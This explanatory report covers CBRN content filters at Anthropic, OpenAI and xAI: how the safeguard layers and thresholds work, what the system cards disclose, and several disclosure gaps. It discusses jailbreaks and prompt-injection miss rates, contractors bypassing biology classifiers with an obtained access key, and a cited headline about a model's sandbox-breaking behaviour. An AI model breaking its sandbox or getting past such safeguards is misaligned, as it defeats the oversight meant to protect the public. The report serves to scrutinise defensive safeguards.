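# Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content filters at frontier AI developers: what is disclosed and what can be checked

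## How CBRN filters work and why developers use them

AI developers use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content filters to try to keep their models from helping people with these kinds of weapons. A training-data filter removes documents or passages from the text a model learns from. A deployed filter is a separate classifier that runs while people use the product and can block a request or an answer. "Frontier" developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, namely Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and a handful of rivals. They publish some of what they know about their filters, mostly in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. They withhold the rest, partly because an attacker could use it.

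### What counts as CBRN content

*Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's model card for a classifier it offers to other developers, defines a category called "indiscriminate weapons". The category covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse the creation of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or of high-yield explosives. A history of the Manhattan Project falls outside it because such a history does not help someone make a weapon.

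Developers of frontier models often narrow the target further. Anthropic said that the protections it introduced in May 2025 target extended, end-to-end assistance beyond what people could already do without a language model, and don't aim to stop someone from looking up a single well-known fact, such as a chemical formula. It chose this target because, as its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes, a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. OpenAI came to a similar view in its system card for ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. If that assumption is wrong, the filters protect less than they seem to, and Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker against threats for which a small amount of guidance would be enough.

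Developers pay most attention to biology and chemistry, and more to biology than chemistry. OpenAI puts both into one risk category but prioritizes biological tests, because it considers the potential harm more severe, and uses those tests to represent the whole category. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for the same priority. A virus can spread far beyond its original target, and material obstacles have shrunk as DNA synthesis has become cheaper and standard laboratory equipment easier to buy, so lack of knowledge is now a larger share of what hinders an attacker. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's advice should matter less for a nuclear weapon, because the main obstacle is obtaining fissile material.

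How much a model helps is less certain. In trials that Anthropic describes in the same post, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and the participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. But drafting a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. An earlier pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory work found no benefit from Claude, though it was too small to settle the question either way. Anthropic itself describes the danger as a low-probability, high-impact scenario. The case for filters therefore depends at least as much on the size of the possible harm as on any demonstrated ability to cause it.

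### One request through the safeguard stack

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how the licensed Ebola vaccine prepares the immune system. The question is harmless, though it mentions a dangerous virus. It passes through several layers of safeguards, each of which might stop a harmful exchange.

The earliest layer filters the training data, long before the student types anything. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of frontier developers, describes how a developer can use keyword lists or classifiers to find and remove training text such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens. The model that answers the student may never have been trained on those protocols, though it will have been trained on plenty of ordinary immunology. Not every member of the Forum mentions this kind of filtering in its safety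 framework. The brief also warns that a model may develop a worrying capability by combining information from training texts that look benign individually.

An input filter can catch a harmful question before the model starts to answer. But at that point there is no answer to check, and a worrying question may still have a safe answer. Meta reports that in some of its internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more.

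The question then reaches the model, along with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. The developer has also taught the model to decline certain requests, a process called refusal training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weaponization and to avoid detailed, actionable help on sensitive biology that also has peaceful uses. Unlike a plain filter, the model can answer in part, for example by explaining the principle of a vaccine but leaving out the lab procedure.

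An output filter checks the model's answer, often while the model is still writing it. ChatGPT agent does this in two stages. A fast classifier first determines only whether the content concerns biology. The Ebola question does, so the system passes the exchange to a slower reasoning model, which determines where the answer falls in OpenAI's list of biological threats and whether the user may see it. The same two-stage check also covers the user's messages and the agent's calls to outside tools.

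Anthropic's 2025 filters also monitored both requests and answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later design in which a probe that uses very little compute screens all traffic. The probe reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. That classifier examines the request and answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the system, calls this an "exchange classifier". The design somewhat blurs the distinction between input and output filters.

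After the student gets an answer, one more layer remains. Account monitoring reviews conversations, sometimes across days or weeks. Anthropic says it can use more powerful classifiers here than in real time because nobody is waiting for a reply. OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers who know about biological threats. It bans users who try to create such a threat and may notify the police in extreme cases. Monitoring is well suited to catching attackers who have to keep coming back, and it provides a backup when the filters fail. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said that even a failure rate of one in 100,000 would not be good enough, and that human monitoring has to catch what automated detection misses.

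Some users are deliberately exempt from some of the safeguards. Anthropic manually vets certain customers and lets them use models without the real-time filters where their work requires it. When it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was building a programme that would give vetted biologists detailed answers on sensitive research while still blocking weaponization.

### From text to score to block

A classifier produces a score, and a threshold turns that score into a decision to block or allow. *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the model card for an older version of Meta's classifier, describes one way to compute the score. The classifier is itself a language model, and it labels text "safe" or "unsafe". Like any language model, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Meta uses the probability that the label begins with "unsafe" as the score, which lies between 0 and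 1. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block a request that scores 0.7, but a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would allow it.

People choose the threshold, and the choice trades one kind of error against another. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that a filter lets through. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Take 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, with invented but plausible results:

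| | Loose threshold (block at 0.9 and above) | Strict threshold (block at 0.5 and above) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests blocked | 80 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Harmful requests let through | 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 4% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 5 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |
| False alarm rate | 0.5% | 6% |

Both columns show the same classifier at different thresholds. The strict threshold cuts misses to a fifth and multiplies false alarms by twelve. A developer that publishes only one of the two rates therefore reveals little about how well its filter works, since any filter can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything.

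System cards often use two related measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, so a recall of 96% means it misses 4%. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful, which is 94% (80 of 85) at the loose threshold and 62% (96 of 156) at the strict one. Precision depends heavily on the mix of traffic, and the mix in the table is unrealistic. If ten requests in a million were harmful, the strict threshold would stop nine or ten of them but also block about 60,000 harmless requests. The loose threshold would stop eight and block about 5,000 harmless requests. When harmful requests are this rare, even a modest false alarm rate means that nearly all blocked requests are harmless.

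This arithmetic is why both companies put a classifier that uses little compute in front of a stronger one that uses more. If a flag from the first classifier leads only to a closer look, its threshold can be strict without annoying anyone. Of the 60 harmless requests it flags, the second classifier might block three, which lowers the false alarm rate that users experience to 0.3%. The second classifier cannot reduce the misses, because the four harmful requests that got past the first never reach it, so the pair's miss rate on that check is at least 4%. OpenAI therefore set the threshold of its topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. It admits that it will sometimes block safe uses because it prefers to catch dangerous exchanges, and Anthropic also acknowledges false alarms.

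Layers combine better when each can block on its own. If the model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and a filter misses 4% of the answers to the other 10, an average of only 0.4 answers per 100 requests get through. This holds only if the filter works as well on those answers as it does in general. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends several imperfect layers whose failures do not coincide. A jailbreak, a way of asking that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse, may defeat both the model's training and the filter. In the worst case, the two layers fail on the same requests and 4 of the 100 get through, as many as with the filter alone.

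### Dual use

The arithmetic depends on requests already being sorted into harmful and harmless. In biology, that sorting is a large part of the difficulty because much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and hostile ends. Someone developing an Ebola vaccine has to know how the virus enters cells and how to work with it safely, and routinely writes about it. A filter triggered by the name of the virus would block many such people. Filtering training data raises the same problem earlier, because the pathogen research that developers might want to remove also enables a model to help with vaccines.

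OpenAI deals with this by sorting biological content into three levels, which Teran compares to a traffic light in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a post for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Red is help with weaponization, for which OpenAI sees hardly any legitimate use. Green is general scientific explanation, which covers the student's question about the Ebola vaccine. Yellow is meaningful practical help with designing, modifying or propagating a self-replicating biological agent, which OpenAI says can include work on vaccines and medicines. Ordinary users get only general answers to yellow requests.

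OpenAI's filter may block a vaccine developer who asks for a detailed laboratory procedure, even though she means no harm and the filter is working as intended. The block is correct under OpenAI's policy, but the scientist would consider it a false alarm. Published false alarm rates usually measure errors against the developer's policy, so they can understate how much the filters hinder legitimate research. Anthropic writes rules for what Claude may and may not help with, then uses them to generate training examples for its classifiers. For example, it says Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

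### How filters became part of release decisions

For some years, the main argument for releasing a new model was that it could not do much harm in this area. Developers tested what the model knew, found that it fell short of a danger threshold and released it with refusal training as the main safeguard. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. A model needs stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, if it reaches the threshold or if Anthropic cannot show that it is far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them.

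With Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it activated stricter protections, including real-time filters, as a precaution. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which OpenAI published that June, promised that the company would not release a model with "High" capability in biology until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. In July, ChatGPT agent became the first product OpenAI treated as "High", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI also said it had no definitive evidence that the product had reached that level, but its earlier models had already been close to it, and the company reasoned that small improvements add up.

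AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the release, said OpenAI's safeguards had become "load-bearing". OpenAI soon treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as well. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company was also applying safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity to a general-purpose model.

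OpenAI claims more for its safeguards than Anthropic does. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI says the safeguards mean that users "cannot cause severe harm" along the routes it has analysed. Anthropic interprets its own standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm. It rejects the idea that safeguards must be 100% effective, partly because nobody can yet reliably quantify the underlying risk. In both cases, the argument for release can now fail even if the capability tests are sound, because the filter may miss more than its developer believes.

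## What developers say about their filters

Most of what outsiders know about CBRN filters comes from the system cards and safety frameworks of the companies that run them. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets out in advance which capabilities require which safeguards. These documents are good evidence of what a company has promised and what it believes about its product, but weaker evidence of how well a filter works, because the company usually chooses the test and decides which results to publish. Users can check some claims themselves, such as whether a blocked question goes to another model, but nobody outside the company can easily check claims about training data.

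### Training data

Anthropic (2026) summarizes its system cards on a page called the Transparency Hub. The entry for Claude Opus 5.5, a September 2026 model, has one sentence on filtering, in which Anthropic says it used several data cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". The entries for Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 use the same phrase, as does Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports no meaningful change in the training section of November's card.

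Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text. Classification means that an automated system sorted the documents into categories. Anthropic doesn't name the categories, which might be languages, levels of quality, spam or dangerous biology. Readers therefore can't tell from the sentence how many detailed pathogen protocols, if any, the company removed.

OpenAI is no more specific about its filters. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model, mentions filtering only for personal information. In its summary of training content under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Filtering for safety might include removing CBRN content, but it could also mean removing only sexual or violent material.

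These passages are stock text that changes little from model to model, and a company may filter CBRN text without mentioning it, so the omission doesn't show that the text was left in. Simply stating whether CBRN text was filtered would be an improvement. A more useful statement would also name the domains the filter targets, give the share of documents it removed, and report whether filtering reduced the trained model's knowledge of those domains.

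The gap matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer's deployed filters and account monitoring don't operate. A company building a product on the model can add a classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard, but an attacker has no reason to. Refusal training comes with the weights, but anyone who has them can train the model further, which may undo the refusal training.

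That leaves the training-data filter as the only layer a user can't simply switch off. A user can still give the model the missing text, in a prompt or through further training, but has to find it first and recognize that it matters. Mistakes are also harder to repair, because a developer can't adjust copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. By contrast, Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust its deployed classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a new jailbreak. A statement about CBRN filtering in a model card therefore matters much more to the case for releasing an open-weight model than it would for GPT-6 Astra.

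### Anthropic's filter for Fable

Developers disclose more about deployed filters, and Anthropic has disclosed a good deal about the one on Claude Fable. Fable is the generally available version of a model that Anthropic also offers to vetted organizations, with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post from August, explains the design. Classifiers check for both requests to carry out a restricted biology task and harmful answers. When a classifier fires, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, instead of a refusal. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

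At launch the filter caught almost every biology question, including harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately made it very broad so that people outside biology could use the model straight away, since refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The post places biology questions on a spectrum from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use research just before the harmful end. Anthropic blocks the harmful and dual-use questions, as well as a "safety margin" of questions that are very likely benign but close to the boundary.

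The August update shrank that margin. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate restricted from permitted content, and described harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now answer many more everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

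Anthropic loosened the filter again with Fable 5.2, released in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on the claude.ai app, the coding tool Claude Code, and Cowork. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

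If Fable 5.1 blocked about as often as the updated Fable 5, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, 1,000 biology fallbacks at launch would have fallen to 150 in August and 90 in November. Readers can't calculate a false alarm rate from these figures, because they would also need to know how many harmless requests the filter checked and how many of the fallbacks were mistakes.

The figures also don't include misses. A developer can reduce blocks without reducing safety by building a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but it can also loosen the threshold, which increases misses, or rewrite the rules so that some content is no longer restricted. The August update combined new rules with retraining. To support the claim that the filter is equally robust, Anthropic would need to run the old and new versions on the same harmful requests and publish both miss rates.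 In the August post, Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, and it doesn't give a rate or the number of requests it tried.

There is one small public measure of how much the filter hinders researchers. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, compares Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The average difference is slight, but the loss in biology could be much larger. For protein design, the page gives scores for Mythos and for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, but not for Fable.

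The fallback is better for users than a refusal, but its safety depends on Opus 5. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and so can't help a malicious user as much. Outsiders will find little in Anthropic's published scores to confirm this. On a benchmark that asks models to design new proteins, Anthropic reports 42.4% for Opus 5 and 40.4% for Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5. On a related benchmark that asks models to rank candidate proteins for laboratory testing, Opus 5 scored 48.0% and Mythos 5 scored 48.2%. Protein design is only one part of biology, though, and tests closer to weapons work might show a wider gap. Opus 5 also has its own filters against weapons requests.

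### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic decides how strict a model's safeguards should be partly by using two capability thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy existing types of chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise and judgment to develop.

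CB-1 closely resembles the threshold Anthropic used in 2025, except that the older one also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had already been giving those less attention. In the February card for Opus 4.6, the sections on chemical risks and on radiological and nuclear risks fit on a single page, while the biology tests take up about a dozen pages. The Transparency Hub entries describe the current filters as a response to chemical and biological capability, and do not specify whether they also cover radiological and nuclear content.

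Anthropic applies a set of safeguards to models it treats as CB-1. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party digest of the card for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, lists real-time classifiers, access controls for users exempt from the classifiers, payments to people who report jailbreaks, monitoring of outside threats, and security against theft of the weights. As with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic applies the safeguards as a precaution and does not claim to have shown that its models have crossed the relevant capability threshold. It applies them even to Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, based on four automated tests and no trials with human participants.

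Anthropic has not placed any of these models at CB-2. It judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. For Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the company relied heavily on red-teaming by experts, who found that the models were weak at producing new ideas and made scientific errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice.

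Anthropic has also changed the wording of the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated novel-weapons threshold among the policy changes since its previous risk report in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new test is harder to meet, and the old wording comes close to Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5. There is a case for the change, because "significant help" is vague and might cover a model that saves an expert some reading.

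Outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, is to the CB-2 threshold. thezvi quotes results from the model's card, including that no report produced with its help has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have triggered it. Until Anthropic publishes one, the threshold depends on the company's judgment.

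Anthropic has two strengths of biology filter, both used on models that it places below CB-2. Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the narrower filter, which aims to block help with known weapons. Opus 5.5 and the Fable models have the broader one, which also restricts dual-use research biology. Anthropic says it chose the narrower filter for Sonnet 5.5 because it estimates that the model's ability to help with new weapons is similar to or below that of Opus 5, and well below that of Opus 5.5. The broader filter therefore seems to be an intermediate step for models that are approaching CB-2, although no formal threshold determines when it applies.

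### Who is exempt

Anthropic's exemptions for vetted customers vary more in degree now than in 2025, when they lifted the real-time filters entirely. At that time, Anthropic's staff checked that each organization was legitimate, followed the company's policies and kept its information secure. Anthropic now also runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related work". Neither the product page for Mythos 5.2 nor the August post on Fable states how many organizations have been admitted or what the looser safeguards still block.

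Vetted users accept more monitoring in return. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. It is preparing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own systems. Until the alternative is ready, some cybersecurity customers who already have zero-data-retention agreements with Anthropic may keep those agreements. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

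OpenAI, by contrast, says it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This changes the model's own refusals and is separate from any deployed filter. Two people may therefore get different answers to the same question, and an outside tester with an unflagged account would see only the answer given to unflagged users.

An attacker could try to exploit any exemption from the filters by stealing an exempt organization's access or posing as one. In 2025 Anthropic listed abuse of exemptions as one way someone might get sustained help from its models, but considered it unlikely. It hired outside firms to watch for leaked access keys, particularly those of exempt organizations.

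The largest gap that Anthropic has disclosed was accidental. According to The Next Web, the blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing reached the people who review suspicious traffic. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened the contractors, but many of the vendors could not have stopped even a CB-1 threat actor from getting through.

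Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the human side of the conversations. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on a single model having flagged the worrying conversations.

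A smaller incident on the same platforms was closer to what Anthropic had worried about in 2025. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

The eleven-month gap is a reason for caution about developers' statements in general. Anthropic had published a detailed account of its real-time filters in May 2025, and nothing suggests it was insincere, but the company didn't know that a large stream of traffic bypassed them. Its February risk report had not covered the feedback platforms. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. A system card's statement that a filter is running shows what the company intended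 and believed, which can differ from what its servers are doing.

### The disclosures side by side

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says it uses safeguards "such as classifiers" in production and that these make jailbreaks much more difficult. But it ran the card's main jailbreak tests, which include biological requests, on the model without those safeguards. The scores therefore measure refusal training, and readers can't use them to judge the filter. OpenAI also keeps revising the card, and in the four weeks after release it added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on a line of always-on agents called dots.

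In the table, "not stated" means that the published sources used for that column don't give an answer. For Anthropic, those sources are the Transparency Hub and product posts, which are much shorter than the full system cards. "Not checked" means that the answer was not checked for this report, which is the case for every question about Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, Mistral Large 4, the Chinese developers of open-weight models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Where the newest OpenAI answer was not checked, the table gives the July 2025 answer for ChatGPT agent.

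| Question | Anthropic: Fable models and Opus 5.5 (broader filter) | Anthropic: Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (narrower filter) | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the developer say it removes CBRN text from training data? | Not stated; "deduplication and classification" only | Not stated; same phrase | Not stated in the training section or the EU summary; rest of card not checked |
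| Does the deployed filter judge inputs or outputs? | Both for Fable; not stated for Opus 5.5 | Not stated; both in 2025 | Not checked; both in 2025, plus calls to tools |
| Which domains does it cover? | Chemical and biological weapons, plus dual-use biology; radiological and nuclear not stated | Chemical and biological weapons; radiological and nuclear not stated | Not checked; biology in 2025 |
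| On which product surfaces does it run? | Tests of Fable 5.2 covered claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork; full list not stated | Not stated | Not checked |
| What is the miss rate? | Not stated | Not stated | Not checked; in 2025 OpenAI set its first-stage topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content |
| What is the false alarm rate? | Not stated; only falls in the number of blocks, by about 85% and later 40% | Not stated | Not checked |
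| How large was the test set? | Not stated | Not stated | Not checked |
| Who ran the test? | Anthropic | Not stated | Not checked |
| What happens on a block? | Fable: Opus 5 answers instead; Opus 5.5: not stated | Not stated | Not checked |
| Who is exempt? | Vetted life scientists, who get looser safeguards on Mythos and Opus models | Vetted life scientists, for Opus and Sonnet models; Haiku not stated | Not checked; in 2025 OpenAI was planning access for vetted biologists |

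Anthropic's most detailed answers concern the filter's design and the treatment of users, including what the filter examines, where a blocked request goes and who can apply for an exemption. Most of the empty cells concern performance. Anthropic also lists the places where customers can use Opus 5, including its own app, its API and three outside cloud services. But a list of where a model is available doesn't establish where its filter runs, as the example of the feedback platforms shows.

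### Reasons for saying little

Anthropic said it published a redacted version of its 2025 safeguards report because the internal version contains proprietary information, information that could enable threat actors, and preliminary analyses it was still refining. These reasons are sensible, but they justify some omissions much better than others.

The concern about attackers applies most clearly to the filter's rules. Someone who had the full constitution, the training examples and the exact threshold could work out which requests would just barely be permitted. Miss rates by topic would help an attacker even more, because they would show where the filter is weakest. A list of product surfaces that lack a filter would be just as useful, at least while those gaps stayed open. Anthropic disclosed the gap on its feedback platforms after closing it, which served the public without helping anyone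 exploit it.

Whether an overall miss rate is safe to publish is harder to judge. Knowing that a filter misses 4% of harmful requests might encourage attackers to keep trying. But the figure doesn't reveal which requests get through, and attackers can learn roughly the same thing by experimenting. Every attempt also risks detection by account monitoring. OpenAI evidently thought a figure of this kind was safe to publish in 2025, when it disclosed the 95% target for its topic classifier.

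Readers need the size of the test set to judge how precise a reported miss rate is, and publishing it gives attackers no obvious help. Suppose a developer reports a miss rate of 4%. If it tested 50 harmful requests and the filter missed 2, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. If it tested 5,000 and the filter missed 200, the range narrows to about 3.5% to 4.6%. Both ranges assume that the test requests resemble what real attackers would send, which may not be true.

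Both companies already publish this sort of information about other tests. Anthropic gave the number of participants and questions in a public red-teaming exercise on its earlier classifiers. In the Astra card, OpenAI prints confidence intervals next to its jailbreak scores, and a reader who knows some statistics can use their width to estimate how many prompts it used. There is little reason to think the same number would be dangerous to publish for a test of the filter. Naming the tester is equally harmless, as is disclosing what happens when the filter blocks a request, since customers soon find that out for themselves.

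Commercial secrecy is a better reason for not disclosing training data. Anthropic calls its data a "proprietary mix", and a rival would gain from knowing the sources and their proportions. But saying whether the company removed CBRN text would reveal almost nothing about the mix. It wouldn't help an attacker much either, although a list of the removed documents would show an attacker what to read.

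False alarm rates are commercially sensitive because customers could use them to compare products. This may be part of why Anthropic publishes the percentage fall in blocks but not the block rate itself. An 85% fall sounds good from any starting point, and here the starting point was a filter that blocked nearly all biology. Avoiding commercial embarrassment is an understandable motive, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding a safety measurement than the risk of helping an attacker.

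The third reason, that an analysis is still preliminary, is partly valid for filters that change with every release, because a miss rate from August may be wrong by November. A developer could report the rate with a date and version, as it already does for capability scores.

There is also a little evidence that Anthropic sometimes redacts more than it needs to. Before publishing the August risk report, it asked an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal documents to review part of the draft. The Next Web reports that the model objected to the complete redaction of one incident and argued that the company could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. The incident concerned a model's behaviour and had no stated link to CBRN filters, and a company's own model is not an independent reviewer. But developers could fill most of the empty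 cells in the table in the way the model suggested, with general descriptions that leave out the dangerous details.

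## Reusing a deployed filter for a new model

When a developer releases a new model, it can build a new filter or reuse the one it has already deployed. Reuse saves time and may be safer than starting again, but the evidence about the filter can then be older than the model. A miss rate describes one filter on one set of requests, so outsiders need to know how much of the older evidence still applies.

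The clearest public example of reuse is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models and now also trades as SpaceXAI. It has said explicitly that it kept one model's filters in place for the next. It also once published a miss rate for its filter alone, a figure Anthropic doesn't give in the summaries of its current models.

### xAI's cards from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

The six cards discussed here date from August 2025 to August 2026. They aren't a complete series, as none covers Grok 4.3, and xAI may have published newer cards since.

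Nolan (2025) reported that July, in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, that Grok 4 had come out without a system card. The card followed more than a month after the release. In the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, xAI says the model's strength in biology led it to deploy "narrow, topically-focused filters across all product surfaces". It also added filters for chemical weapons. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the web app, compared with 22% for human experts.

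xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which carries the same date, explains what the filters look for. It lists five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, beginning with planning. If a filter detects a request for detailed help with one of them, the user gets a brief message declining to answer. Neither document gives a miss rate. xAI does report that Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of harmful requests in chat, even with jailbreaks, but that test covered many kinds of crime and xAI doesn't say whether the filters were running.

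xAI gave Grok 4 no filter for radiological or nuclear weapons, relying instead on the system prompt and the model's refusals. It also hadn't tested Grok 4's knowledge of these weapons. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information, so a model is less likely to have trained on it, and that close monitoring makes nuclear material hard to obtain. The weapons filters described in the five later model cards also target only biology and chemistry.

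In September 2025, xAI explicitly claimed reuse for Grok 4 Fast, a quicker and cheaper model. *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that xAI's filters "remain deployed across all product surfaces", but gives no figures for them and doesn't mention a new test. Grok 4 Fast scored slightly lower than Grok 4 had through the programming interface, with 54.5% against 60% on the virology test and 77.5% against 83% on a test of hazardous chemistry. A request that got past the filter was therefore unlikely to do more harm than before. But xAI hadn't published a miss rate for the filters with Grok 4 either, so readers had no earlier measurement to apply to the new model.

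xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) introduces a "new and more robust input filter model" and gives its miss rate on requests for restricted knowledge. xAI measured this rate once with direct requests and once with prompt injection, which adds text to the input that is meant to override a system's instructions.

| Restricted knowledge | Miss rate, direct requests | Miss rate, prompt injection |
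| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Chemistry | 0.00 | 0.12 |

These are the only figures for the filter alone in the six cards. They are useful because they include a bad result, a biology miss rate nearly seven times as high under attack. But xAI doesn't give the number of prompts or a false alarm rate, and every prompt was a single message rather than a conversation. The figures also describe a replacement filter. If the new filter was "more robust", the filter that had "remained deployed" in September was presumably less robust, and xAI never published the size of the difference.

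In the same card, xAI disclosed an error that had carried over from Grok 4's card to Grok 4 Fast's. It had used the same refusal test for both models and for Grok 4.1. The test has prompts in six languages, but a settings mistake limited the two earlier results to the English ones. Those results showed an answer rate of 0.00 for direct requests. With all six languages included, the two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 5% and 7% of direct requests. Part of the gap may come from differences between the models. The error affected the test of the model's refusals, and xAI doesn't say whether the filter's test had the same fault.

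By April 2026 the figures were missing again. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) repeats a sentence from November saying that the input filter refuses "almost all direct requests" about restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but omits the table that supported it and the less favorable results for prompt injection. xAI may have rerun the test and left out the results, or it may have copied the sentence. There is some reason to suspect copying, because another repeated passage is outdated. It says that the model does worse than the human baseline on a set of genetic cloning problems. This was true of Grok 4.1, but in the new card's results Grok 4.20 scored 67% and the humans 60%.

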